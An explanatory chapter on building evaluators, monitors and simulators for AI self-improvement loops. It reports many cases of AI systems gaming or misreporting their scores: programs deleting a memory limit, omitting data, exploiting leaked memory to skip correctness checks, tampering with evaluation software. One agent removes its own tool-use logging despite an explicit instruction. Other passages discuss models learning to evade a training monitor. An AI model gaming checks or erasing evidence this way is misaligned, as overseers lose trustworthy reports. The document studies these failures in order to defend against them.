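An executable metric is the usual first choice of verifier when a candidate is a program or produces something a program can check. Running the metric takes little enough compute to screen thousands of candidates, and a persuasive explanation does not affect the result. But the code measures only what its author thought of. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes expert users of AlphaEvolve spending many months discovering the constraints and rewards that steered the system towards valid solutions.

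### AlphaEvolve's evaluation function

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of scored programs. In each cycle it shows a few of them to a language model, asks for an edit, scores the edited program and stores the result. The user usually supplies the evaluator that does the scoring (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). According to Google DeepMind (2026), by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had gone from pilot testing to being a core component of Google's infrastructure.

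*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes this evaluator as a Python function that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers for the search to maximize. If a mathematician wants the largest possible graph with some property, the function runs the candidate program to generate a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. It doesn't need to judge the program itself, however strange the code is.

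The user also marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may edit. The rest of the file, including the evaluation function, stays fixed.

A harder example is AlphaEvolve's search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. For two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 algorithm repeatedly. Each candidate was a program that searched for such methods by adjusting numbers step by step. The evaluator ran each program on several matrix sizes from many random starting points, and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximate method could not pass as exact.

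The candidates could rewrite their own loss function, the measure of error they minimised while searching. One successful version added random noise to the target it had to match. The evaluator examined only the finished multiplication method, whereas scores based on the candidates' own loss would have become meaningless.

### Choosing the quantity

It is safest to score candidates on the quantity closest to the true objective that is still practical to measure. AlphaEvolve timed candidates on real chips to speed up a kernel (a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator chip) used in training Gemini, Google's language model. The winner was 23% faster on average than the version experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The cut in training time is closer to what Google wanted, so it is the more useful figure for judging a claim of self-improvement.

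Often the goal has two parts and somebody has to choose an exchange rate between them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to problems in computer systems research such as scheduling and load balancing. One task was to reorder a table before a language model reads it, so that neighbouring rows begin alike and the model can reuse earlier computation. The hit rate is the share of the text it can reuse. The score was

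0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 × 1/(1 + runtime)

If runtime is measured in seconds, cutting it from 3 to 1 raises this score by 0.125, as much as adding 25 percentage points to the hit rate. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same Berkeley group, gives the weights as 0.95 for hit rate and 0.05 for runtime. The same saving in runtime is then worth only 1.3 percentage points of hit rate. A loop could easily keep different programs under the two formulas, and neither formula shows which program a user would prefer. Measuring the total time to answer a query, including reordering, would avoid the need to choose weights, though it would take more compute per candidate.

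Reporting several metrics separately can also help. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several often improved the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that do well on different metrics give the language model more varied examples to build on.

### Keeping correctness apart from the score

A speed metric needs a correctness check, because a program that does nothing is very fast. Multiplying the speedup by the fraction of tests passed can still rank a broken program above a correct one. A candidate that runs four times as fast as the original and passes 95% of the tests scores 3.8, while a fully correct one that runs three times as fast scores 3, so the loop builds on the broken candidate.

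Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* avoids this by splitting the evaluation into three stages. Validation checks for syntax errors and security problems without running the candidate's core logic. Verification runs functional tests in an isolated environment. The third stage measures performance, but only for candidates that pass the first two. Failing validation ends the evaluation, with a penalty as large as −10¹².

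A flat penalty for every wrong program would give the search very little guidance. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* therefore recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four tests out of five, and suggests treating even hard constraints as soft penalties. But if the reward for speed can exceed the penalty, a fast, wrong program could outscore a correct one. One safer scheme gives a program that fails any test a score between −1 and 0, depending on how many it passes, and scores a program that passes them all by its speedup over the original. Passing more tests still raises the score, but no wrong program can outscore a correct one.

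A task is even better if no candidate can be wrong. In the kernel problem, AlphaEvolve controlled only how the program cut a large multiplication into pieces, so the mathematical operation stayed the same. In Google's data centres, where a simulator scored the candidates, AlphaEvolve's code only ranked machines that the scheduler had already found suitable for a job.

AlphaEvolve did not have this protection when it edited the low-level code of an attention kernel directly. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version, which was 32% faster, was correct for all possible inputs. Random tests are fast enough to run on every candidate, and the slower expert check has to happen only once.

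Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits automated search because many of its correctness checks are simple. A script can easily check that a load balancer has scheduled every task or that a router has forwarded every packet. They note that the plan a database follows to answer a query is harder to check, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified plan still gives the same answers. Any executable check of such plans will therefore be incomplete.

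### Running cheap tests first

AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate, which is practical only if most candidates are rejected earlier. To save computing, it uses an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult test sets in which a candidate must do well on one set before it reaches the next.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea. It first gave each new agent ten coding tasks to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed got 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked in the top two of the archive went on to a 200-task evaluation. Even with this staged testing, a run took about two weeks.

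Noise in a small test set inflates the winning candidate's score. This happened on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, where the search used 50 tasks and the score on them rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The rest looks real, because an agent evolved and selected using only SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

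Noise can also make a quick early test reject good candidates. GEPA, another open-source search system, runs a full evaluation only if a candidate first improves on a small batch of cases. Cheng and colleagues report that GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of proposals in a network-congestion problem where the timing of traffic varied randomly between runs. Many of those proposals may have been bad, but no one could tell from a single noisy comparison. Cheng and colleagues recommend evaluating each candidate several times and using the median.

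For expensive systems, they suggest a longer cascade that starts with a rough cost model, moves through increasingly detailed simulators and then an emulator, and ends with the real system. Each stage only has to be good enough to decide which candidates move on to the next. A builder can test a stage by sending a random sample of the candidates it rejected through the rest of the cascade and counting how many succeed.

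### Varying the workloads

A metric that always runs the same cases rewards programs that suit those cases. In the kernel problem, Novikov and colleagues collected realistic input sizes from the kernel's users, used half in the search and kept the other half to test whether the result generalised.

Cheng and colleagues studied how to schedule a job so that it meets its deadline at the lowest cost. The job can run on cheap cloud machines that the provider may withdraw at any moment, or on expensive ones that stay available. OpenEvolve searched for policies using 30% of the records of past availability, and its best policy saved 7% more on average than the best published method. That average includes the 30% used in the search, so testing on only the other 70% would have been cleaner.

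Policies from a search that used only one pattern of availability did worse on unfamiliar workloads. Using more diverse cases reduced the problem. The follow-up paper also recommends a separate validation set and a penalty on program length, since a program that hard-codes answers tends to get longer as it covers more cases.

### Making the score smooth enough to guide search

The number of multiplications in a method for multiplying matrices is a whole number that may stay the same for hundreds of candidates, so AlphaEvolve also scored how often a program reached its best result. A candidate that finds a 49-multiplication method from 30% of starting points has the same multiplication count as one that finds it from 10%, but it is more promising for finding a 48-multiplication method.

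Failed programs can be worth keeping for the same reason. In the table-reordering problem, one candidate hit the 600-second time limit. When Cheng and colleagues added an automatic repair step, the repaired version finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

But feedback can be too detailed. In the cloud-scheduling problem, the search reduced costs by 7.7% when it received only the total cost. Adding descriptions of the five worst scenarios raised the reduction to 13.0%, but a full breakdown of every record lowered it to 10.2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The more detail the feedback gives about particular cases, the easier it is for the language model to make changes that fix only those cases.

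A smooth score also has to be repeatable. Timings depend on the hardware and on whatever else is running, so Cheng and colleagues had to isolate their experiments to keep interference out of the measurements. Without isolation, a loop that tries thousands of candidates will partly select those that happened to run when the machine was less busy.

### Restricting what a candidate can edit

OpenEvolve can prompt a language model to make small patches to marked blocks or to rewrite the whole file. Cheng and colleagues report that whole-file rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and more subtle.

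One task was to place models on graphics processors (GPUs) at the lowest cost without exceeding the GPUs' memory. A rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, then caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. In another task, the candidate was supposed to improve only the function that chose routes for copying data between clouds. A full rewrite left out some of the data, which lowered the cost by 90%.

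Patches prevented these failures because the memory limit and the list of data could sit outside the editable blocks, so the evaluator did not have to check that they were intact. Cheng and colleagues compare limits on the number of changed lines to the penalties that reinforcement learning uses to keep a model close to its previous behaviour. But removing a memory limit takes only a small edit, so in that case the protection came from restricting where the candidate could write, not how much. They advise starting with patches and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety, after stripping the file of any code that does not need to evolve.

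The evidence for this is a set of examples and includes no hacking rate for either kind of edit. Patches also can't stop a candidate from exploiting the task through its ordinary output. In one load-balancing problem, a program had to spread the parts of a language model, called experts, over several GPUs. One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The remedy was a rule requiring at least one copy of each expert.

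### How candidates pass without succeeding

That load balancer exploits incomplete tests, as the most common class of exploit does. The candidate does what the evaluator measures but skips a requirement that no test checks.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, counted suspected exploits in a search for the best way to pack 26 circles into a unit square. The score is the sum of the radii, and the best human result is 2.634. A second agent read each candidate's code and rejected those that seemed to exploit the scoring function. It flagged 7.8% of candidates from the stronger of two OpenAI models in one setting and 16.6% in another, and none from the weaker model. The experiment covered only one task, with two runs per setting, but results without the detector support the difference between the models. The stronger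 model's runs then produced scores above ten billion, while the weaker model's best scores stayed plausible.

Arithmetic rules out a score of ten billion. The 26 circles cannot cover more than the square's area of 1, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 after the runs without a detector. The best remaining score was 2.636, the same as in the best run with the detector, so the detector did not visibly improve the final result here. A simple upper limit inside the evaluator would have removed the absurd scores during the search, but it would not catch a false claim of 2.65.

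Candidates can also pass by finding a leaked answer instead of working it out. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used an evolutionary loop to write kernels for Nvidia's chips. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code. Outside users soon found that some results did not hold up, and one measured a slowdown of about three times. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the correctness check. Memory left over from computing the reference answer could end up as a kernel's output, so the output matched the reference even though the kernel had not done the work.

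The evaluator had a correctness check and a timer, but the candidate and the reference shared memory. Running them in separate processes and changing the inputs between runs would make this kind of leak much harder. An upper limit on speed would also have helped. A kernel has to read its inputs and write its outputs, and the chip's memory bandwidth sets a minimum time for that. Researchers should investigate any faster result before announcing it.

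Candidates can also alter the tests or the scoring code. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that less often claimed to have used a tool, such as a test suite, when they had not. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code logged whenever it really used a tool. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. The detector could no longer find the false claims, but the agent had not solved the problem.

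Zhang and colleagues discovered this by reading the agent's code, which they could do because the archive records every modification. The underlying mistake was letting a candidate produce the evidence for its own score. Removing the markers would have had no effect if the software that runs the tools had kept the log, outside the code that the agent could edit. An instruction in a prompt cannot replace that separation.

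The remaining class is special-casing, where a program treats the visible test cases differently from all others. The invoice program with its table of 200 known dates is an extreme example. Milder forms are harder to spot because a program may contain a reasonable rule that fits the tests better than the real task. A held-out set drawn from the real task can expose both.

### Watching how a candidate passes

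Most of these exploits leave traces in the candidate's actions, even when its final output passes every test. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tried to use those traces during reinforcement learning for coding agents.

The team built training tasks from pull requests (proposed code changes) in public software projects. It split each accepted change into the repair and the tests, then required the tests to fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent saw the broken project and a description of the problem, and its reward depended on the tests. The team had already deleted later versions from each project's history, since they could reveal the repair, and turned off network access for tasks that did not need it.

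Agents still found shortcuts. An automated review of their trajectories, the full records of their actions, found that 4.3% retrieved material containing the solution. Those trajectories passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all trajectories. About 30% overfitted to visible tests, and these passed 51.6% of the time. The 8.3% that tampered with the evaluation software passed 41.5% of the time. Tampering may still have helped, because agents may tamper mostly when they are stuck on a hard task.

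The team then added a monitor to the training. It recorded each agent's commands, network use, file edits and version-control operations, and checked them against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request. A match reduced the reward. After each stretch of training, another agent reviewed a sample of trajectories, focusing on those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and added recurring new shortcuts to the list.

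The table compares two models, one trained without the monitor and one with it, on three versions of SWE-bench. A solution that passes the tests counts as "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" if it doesn't. The last column is the sum of clean and hacked passes.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
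| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

An acceptance gate based only on test results would have selected the model trained without monitoring, which passed nearly 8 points more often, but 42% of its passes involved a flagged shortcut. The share of clean passes fell sharply late in that run, and someone watching only the tests could have missed the decline because the test pass rate could stay high.

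### How much the monitor proves

The fall in hacked passes shows that the model learned to avoid what the monitor penalises. The rise in clean passes is harder to interpret, because the monitor used in training also defines "clean". If the model learned a shortcut that was not on the list, passes obtained that way would count as clean.

By a rough calculation from the team's figures, without the monitor about 65% of the trajectories that raised no alarm passed the tests, and with it about 61% did. The share of trajectories that raised no alarm rose from 62.2% to nearly 99%, and this increase accounts for the whole gain in clean passes.

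One encouraging explanation is that agents take shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, in which case the monitored model was attempting a harder mix of tasks honestly and succeeding almost as often. But the monitored model may instead have swapped familiar shortcuts for unfamiliar ones. To cancel the 20-point gain, about a third of its clean passes would have to be hidden shortcuts, assuming the other model had no hidden ones. That would be a lot, especially with a reviewer updating the list, although it is less than the share of known shortcuts among the other model's passes.

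False alarms could also exaggerate the gain. An agent might look at the original pull request and still work out a correct repair by itself. The clean score counts that as a failure, so a model can raise its score by no longer looking at the pull request, without getting better at repairs.

The Qwen Team reports no independent check of the monitor in this experiment. Researchers could run both models where the shortcuts are impossible, with no network access, no revealing history and tests that the agent can neither see nor edit, and compare their ordinary pass rates. People could also examine a random sample of passes that did not trigger the monitor. Builders of similar systems could keep a second monitor that uses different patterns and never affects the reward. If the second monitor still triggers often while the training monitor triggers less, the model is probably learning to avoid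 detection.

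## Using a simulator in place of the world

Some candidates are too risky or too expensive to test thousands of times in the real world. A bad scheduling rule could stall a data centre, and testing a customer-service agent requires customers for it to talk to. A simulator lets the loop score these candidates, but a candidate can then score highly because it fits the simulator, even if it would work poorly in the real world.

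Builders use four main kinds of simulator, and each kind has its own typical errors.

| Kind | What it returns | What it costs | Where its errors come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written simulator | The next state, computed from physical laws, business rules or recorded workloads | Expert time to build, then computing for each run | Effects the builders left out, bugs, and records of a world that would have reacted |
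| Learned world model | A predicted next state, often with a reward | Real data and a training run, then a small amount of computing per step | Situations that were rare in the data, and small errors that add up over many steps |
| Language model imitating software | The text of a program's reply, sometimes with a final verdict | A prompt, then a model call per action | Invented records and missed changes to stored data |
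| Language model playing a user | Messages, sometimes with a rating | A prompt, then a model call per turn | Too much patience and politeness, and too little variety |

τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, combines a real database for the agent to work on with a language model that plays the customer.

### Replaying a data centre's workload

Google's scheduler assigns incoming jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no new job fits and those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to choose among suitable machines. Each candidate function scored a machine using the processors and memory it had free and the amounts the job needed. The simulator replayed snapshots of past jobs and machine capacity from across Google's data centres.

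Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning function on more recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the rule Google was already using, so Google deployed it everywhere. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator and showed that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources. These measurements are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on the simulator.

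The task suited simulation unusually well. Placing a job is mostly arithmetic, since a job that needs 4 gigabytes of memory leaves its machine with 4 gigabytes less. The function ranked suitable machines, which gave it few ways to reach a strange state. Most of the recorded jobs would also have arrived regardless of what the scheduler did.

Recordings are much less reliable when the world reacts to what the system does. A simulator that replays last year's sales cannot show how customers would respond to a new price. The economist Robert Lucas similarly warned in 1976 that government policy rules based on past behaviour can fail once people adapt to them.

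Problems with physics simulators have been known for longer. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that walked and swam in a simulated world, and warned that evolution would find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. He also had to prevent tall creatures from scoring a high speed by falling over. A year later Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulation and ran them on the real one. The behaviour carried over very well when the simulation contained a realistic amount of random noise, and less well otherwise.

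### How a search finds the simulator's errors

Suppose a simulated robot has to cross a room quickly. The simulator is accurate except that when a foot lands at an unusual angle, the floor throws the robot forward instead of slowing it down. In records of ordinary walking, one step in 1,000 lands this way, so the simulator is 99.9% accurate when tested on those records.

The loop starts with ordinary walking policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. One of them happens to land at the bad angle on 1% of its steps. It crosses the simulated room slightly faster than the others, so the loop keeps it. Some of its variants land that way more often and are faster still. After enough rounds, the best policy lands at the bad angle on nearly every step. The simulator is still 99.9% accurate on the original records, but it is wrong about almost every step the winning policy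 takes, and the real robot would probably fall over.

A search that picks the policy with the highest simulator score favors policies that the simulator overrates. Errors that underrate a policy can only make the search miss a good candidate. The errors left in the winner's score therefore mostly inflate it, just as the winner in best-of-N selection tends to have been lucky.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give a bound that shows why average accuracy offers so little protection. In simplified form:

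|V_real − V_sim| ≤ κ × C × (average one-step error on the data)

V is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. C reflects how much a wrong next state can change later rewards. The important term is κ, the largest ratio between how often any policy under consideration visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. In the walking example κ is about 1,000, so a simulator with an average error of 0.1% on the data can still be wrong at every step a policy takes.

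### What the theory guarantees

One might hope that a good simulator would at least rank policies correctly, even if its scores were slightly off. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this hope fails for almost any simulator when policies can vary smoothly. It defines a simulator as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

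where J is a policy's expected total reward. In other words, π is better in the world and π′ is better in the simulator.

The main result is that every imperfect simulator is exploitable, with two exceptions. One is the trivial case where all policies earn the same reward in either the simulator or the world. The other is the case where the simulator makes wrong predictions but still puts all policies in the same order by reward as in the world.

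The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the same reward function in the simulator and the world. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open region, meaning some policy that chooses randomly among its actions and every policy with slightly different probabilities.

At each policy, there is a direction of adjustment that raises the real reward fastest and a direction that raises the simulated reward fastest. If these directions agree at every policy, the simulator and the world rank all policies the same way. If they disagree anywhere, some small adjustment raises the simulated reward while lowering the real one, so the simulator ranks the adjusted policy above the original even though it performs worse in the world. Limiting the search to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem.

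The theorem shows that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that the misranking will harm a self-improvement loop. The two policies may differ only trivially, and the search may never compare them. The theorem also does not cover a loop that chooses from a finite list of programs, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives no general condition that would make such a list safe.

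A companion result limits how large the reversals can be. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the simulator's worst error in any situation, measured as the most by which it misstates the probability of any set of next states. Let H be the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead matter. Rearranging the published formula gives a tolerance

ε = H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

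and a guarantee: the simulator never favours one policy by more than ε while the world favours the other by more than ε.

Long tasks need a far more accurate simulator than short ones. If the worst error is 1% and the horizon is 10 steps, ε is 0.83 out of a maximum total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, ε is about 50 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee. Reducing the worst error to 0.1% lowers ε to 9 at that longer horizon.

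The tolerance gives a rule for accepting candidates. If a candidate's simulated gain over the current version is more than ε, its real performance cannot be worse than the current version's by more than ε. In practice, the hard part is finding δ, because δ is the worst error over all situations, including those nobody has recorded.

### Training a simulator on its own weak points

Since a search will look for the simulator's errors anyway, Dann and colleagues propose looking for them first. They treat the construction of a simulator as a game between two players:

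min over simulators of [ max over policies of |V_real(policy) − V_sim(policy)| ]

A simulator can be trained through a game in which one player looks for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. Ordinary training instead minimises the average error over the available data.

Checking every policy is impossible, so the practical method uses a separate network, the critic, to estimate how far the simulator's predicted next state is from the real one. A data-collecting policy then acts in the real environment and earns reward for reaching situations where that error is large. The simulator trains on the new data, the critic updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest possible error in any policy's value is at most a constant times the most reward that a data-collecting policy could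 earn.

The method was tested on five control tasks, using initial data that under-represented difficult regions, such as the moment a foot touches the ground. Compared with ordinary training on that data, it reduced prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In the pendulum task, error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so anyone choosing a simulator by average accuracy would have rejected the new one.

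In a harder test, each method had a million steps in the target environment to build a simulator, and new policies were then trained entirely inside it. Policies trained in the new method's simulator came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulator failed on three. The baseline differed in both its training objective and how it collected data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

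The "real" environment in these experiments was itself a physics simulator, where an error-seeking policy can crash repeatedly without doing harm. With a physical robot or paying customers, the same search would need strict safety limits, which would leave some regions unexplored.

### Language models that imitate software

Agents for office work or customer service need software to practise on, and building a test copy of every program takes a lot of engineering. Li, Inan and colleagues replaced the software with a language model in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025). In their method, Simia-RL, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini receives a description of the available tools, the format of their replies, one example session and the interaction so far. When the agent calls a tool, o4-mini writes a plausible reply. If the agent asks for a customer profile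 that is not in the prompt, o4-mini can make up an email address and a date of birth.

At the end of the session, o4-mini also decides whether the agent has completed the task. That verdict is the reward, so the same model acts as both simulator and judge.

Li and colleagues compared this with training in the real software of OfficeBench, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Word, Excel and email. They took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on example sessions, trained it further on tasks in a single application, and then tested it on tasks that required two or three.

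| | Two applications | Three applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After training in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After training in the simulated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Agents did better after practicing on a simulated version of the software than on the real software. Li and colleagues attribute this to better feedback. The real software returned short, fixed error messages, while the simulated version returned messages that explained the problem. In one case the message described a conflict with a lunch break, which helped the agent change its plan and earn the reward.

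The lead is small, though. The benchmark's percentages are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so the simulated version was ahead by about two tasks on one set and three on the other. The explanations may also have worked as lessons from a stronger model, since o4-mini solves 86.3% of the two-application tasks and 70.9% of the three-application ones. If so, real software with more helpful error messages might do just as well.

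*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of such simulators on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, a language model received all the stored data and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change to the data. Running the code gave the correct answer.

When a call left the data unchanged, all seven models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99% of the time. When a call changed the data, they were right only 10% to 23% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% when there was one change, but no model exceeded 4% when there were five. Accuracy was somewhat higher again on certain larger updates that repeated the same simple change many times.

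Simulators often gave the right reply even when they predicted the wrong data. Liu and colleagues looked at cases with three or more changes in which the predicted data was wrong, and found that four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of them. An agent could read that a refund had gone through when the simulator had failed to update the balance. The agent could not tell this from the conversation, and if a later step relied on the balance, a correct action could be penalized or a wrong one rewarded.

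These figures overstate the practical problem in one way, because a prediction counted as wrong if a single field differed, even a timestamp that no model could have known without running the code. In the main tests, the models also ran without extended reasoning, which Simia-RL uses. On the other hand, Simia-RL's task is harder because it doesn't have the tool's code or a full copy of the data.

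The two studies are compatible if a simulator can be less accurate for training than for scoring. An agent in a simulated office can learn useful habits, such as reading an error message before trying again, even when some of the records are wrong. The training also lasted only 64 steps, which gave the agent little time to discover errors it could exploit for reward. The final test used the real software, a safeguard that would be missing from a loop that kept whichever agent o4-mini judged most successful.

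Where practical, code, rather than a language model, should keep a simulator's records. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used language models to write more than 2,000 small databases with built-in business rules. Each database rejects changes that break its rules. An agent succeeds only if the final records match a target, ignoring details such as timestamps. During the simulation, the language model plays only the customer.

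### Overfitting to a simulated customer

The simulated customer can be a weak point even when the database check is exact. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They ran the training with the customer at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The customer's replies were very predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0.

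The agent trained with the predictable customer learned faster and earned more reward in training. It also kept its high scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer there too. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first agent.

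Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the first agent learning phrasings that drew hints or favourable answers from the particular model playing the customer. The correctness check could not prevent this because the agent did produce the right database, though it had learned to do so with a simulated customer that does not exist outside training.

The experiment did not involve people, and GPT-4.1 may share habits with DeepSeek-V3.2 that human customers lack. A higher temperature also probably changes a simulated customer's wording more than its character. Zeng and colleagues regard temperature as only a first step. They suggest using several models as customers, giving them different personalities and having them interrupt or make mistakes. The test with a second model is easy to copy, however, and a falling score on it is a good reason to stop training.

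### Simulated customers compared with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults online to replace the simulated customers in 165 τ-bench tasks about airlines and shops. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which let the researchers compare people with other people. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

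The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose models used in place of people made the tasks easier, with success rates of up to 77.8%. Four models specially trained to imitate people or users gave success rates below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

The customers' messages help to explain the difference. The table shows the share of messages with each feature, for people and for GPT-4o.

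| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person who wants to return something may ask for help with a return and wait for questions. A simulated customer often gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date in its first message, because its prompt contains them. When the agent makes a mistake, people are more likely to complain, while simulated customers tend to suggest an alternative. The agent therefore gets little practice with missing information or impatient customers. Training models to be helpful assistants may be part of the cause. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which better assistants did not make better simulated users.

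Simulated customers also gave generous ratings. After each conversation, people answered questions about the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. It was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. GPT-5.1 may have been more generous overall because a tedious exchange doesn't use up a language model's time or patience, and because the agent's style is close to its own.

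People often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check of the database, too. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. People can be wrong because a customer can't see that the agent has changed the wrong record. The check can be wrong because it compares the database with one fixed target, so it can reject a valid solution or fail to recognise a correct refusal.

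Making a simulated customer more realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect the differences they had found between simulated and human customers, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best of the 31 models scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

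### Realistic conversation and useful scores

An improvement loop does not need a customer who sounds human. It needs one who leads to the right choice between candidates. One way to measure agreement on results is the expected calibration error, which groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gap in success rates:

ECE = Σ w_b × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here p_sim(b) and p_human(b) are the agent's success rates on tasks of difficulty b with simulated and human customers, and w_b is the share of tasks at that difficulty. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had an error of 9.6 percentage points. Two groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o was nearly as close to people as the study could measure. Yet its communication style was among the least human of the main models. GPT-5.1 sounded more like a person but had an error of 17.2 points.

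Simulated customers can mislead a loop that ranks agents if they favour a particular kind of agent. An error that added 14 points to every agent's score would leave the ranking unchanged. But suppose a careful agent always asks for missing details and succeeds 75% of the time, whether or not the request is complete. A hasty agent never asks, and succeeds with 85% of complete requests and 40% of incomplete ones. If 90% of simulated customers give complete requests, the hasty agent scores 80.5% and the loop picks it. If only half of real customers do, it succeeds 62.5% of the time, less often than the careful agent.

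Zhou and colleagues tested only one agent with human users, so their trials cannot show how often such reversals happen. For anyone building an improvement loop, this is the main gap in the evidence on simulated users.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate with simulated users can be lower or higher than its rate with real people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The set included three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five simulated runs. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in every simulated run, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five simulated runs.

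These errors nearly cancelled out on average. The choice of tasks fixed the simulated success rate at 50%, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. The simulator would look fairly accurate from those two averages alone, but the average gap within the difficulty groups was 15.1 points. Some of that gap is probably noise. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so a few tasks in the "impossible" group may have been solvable.

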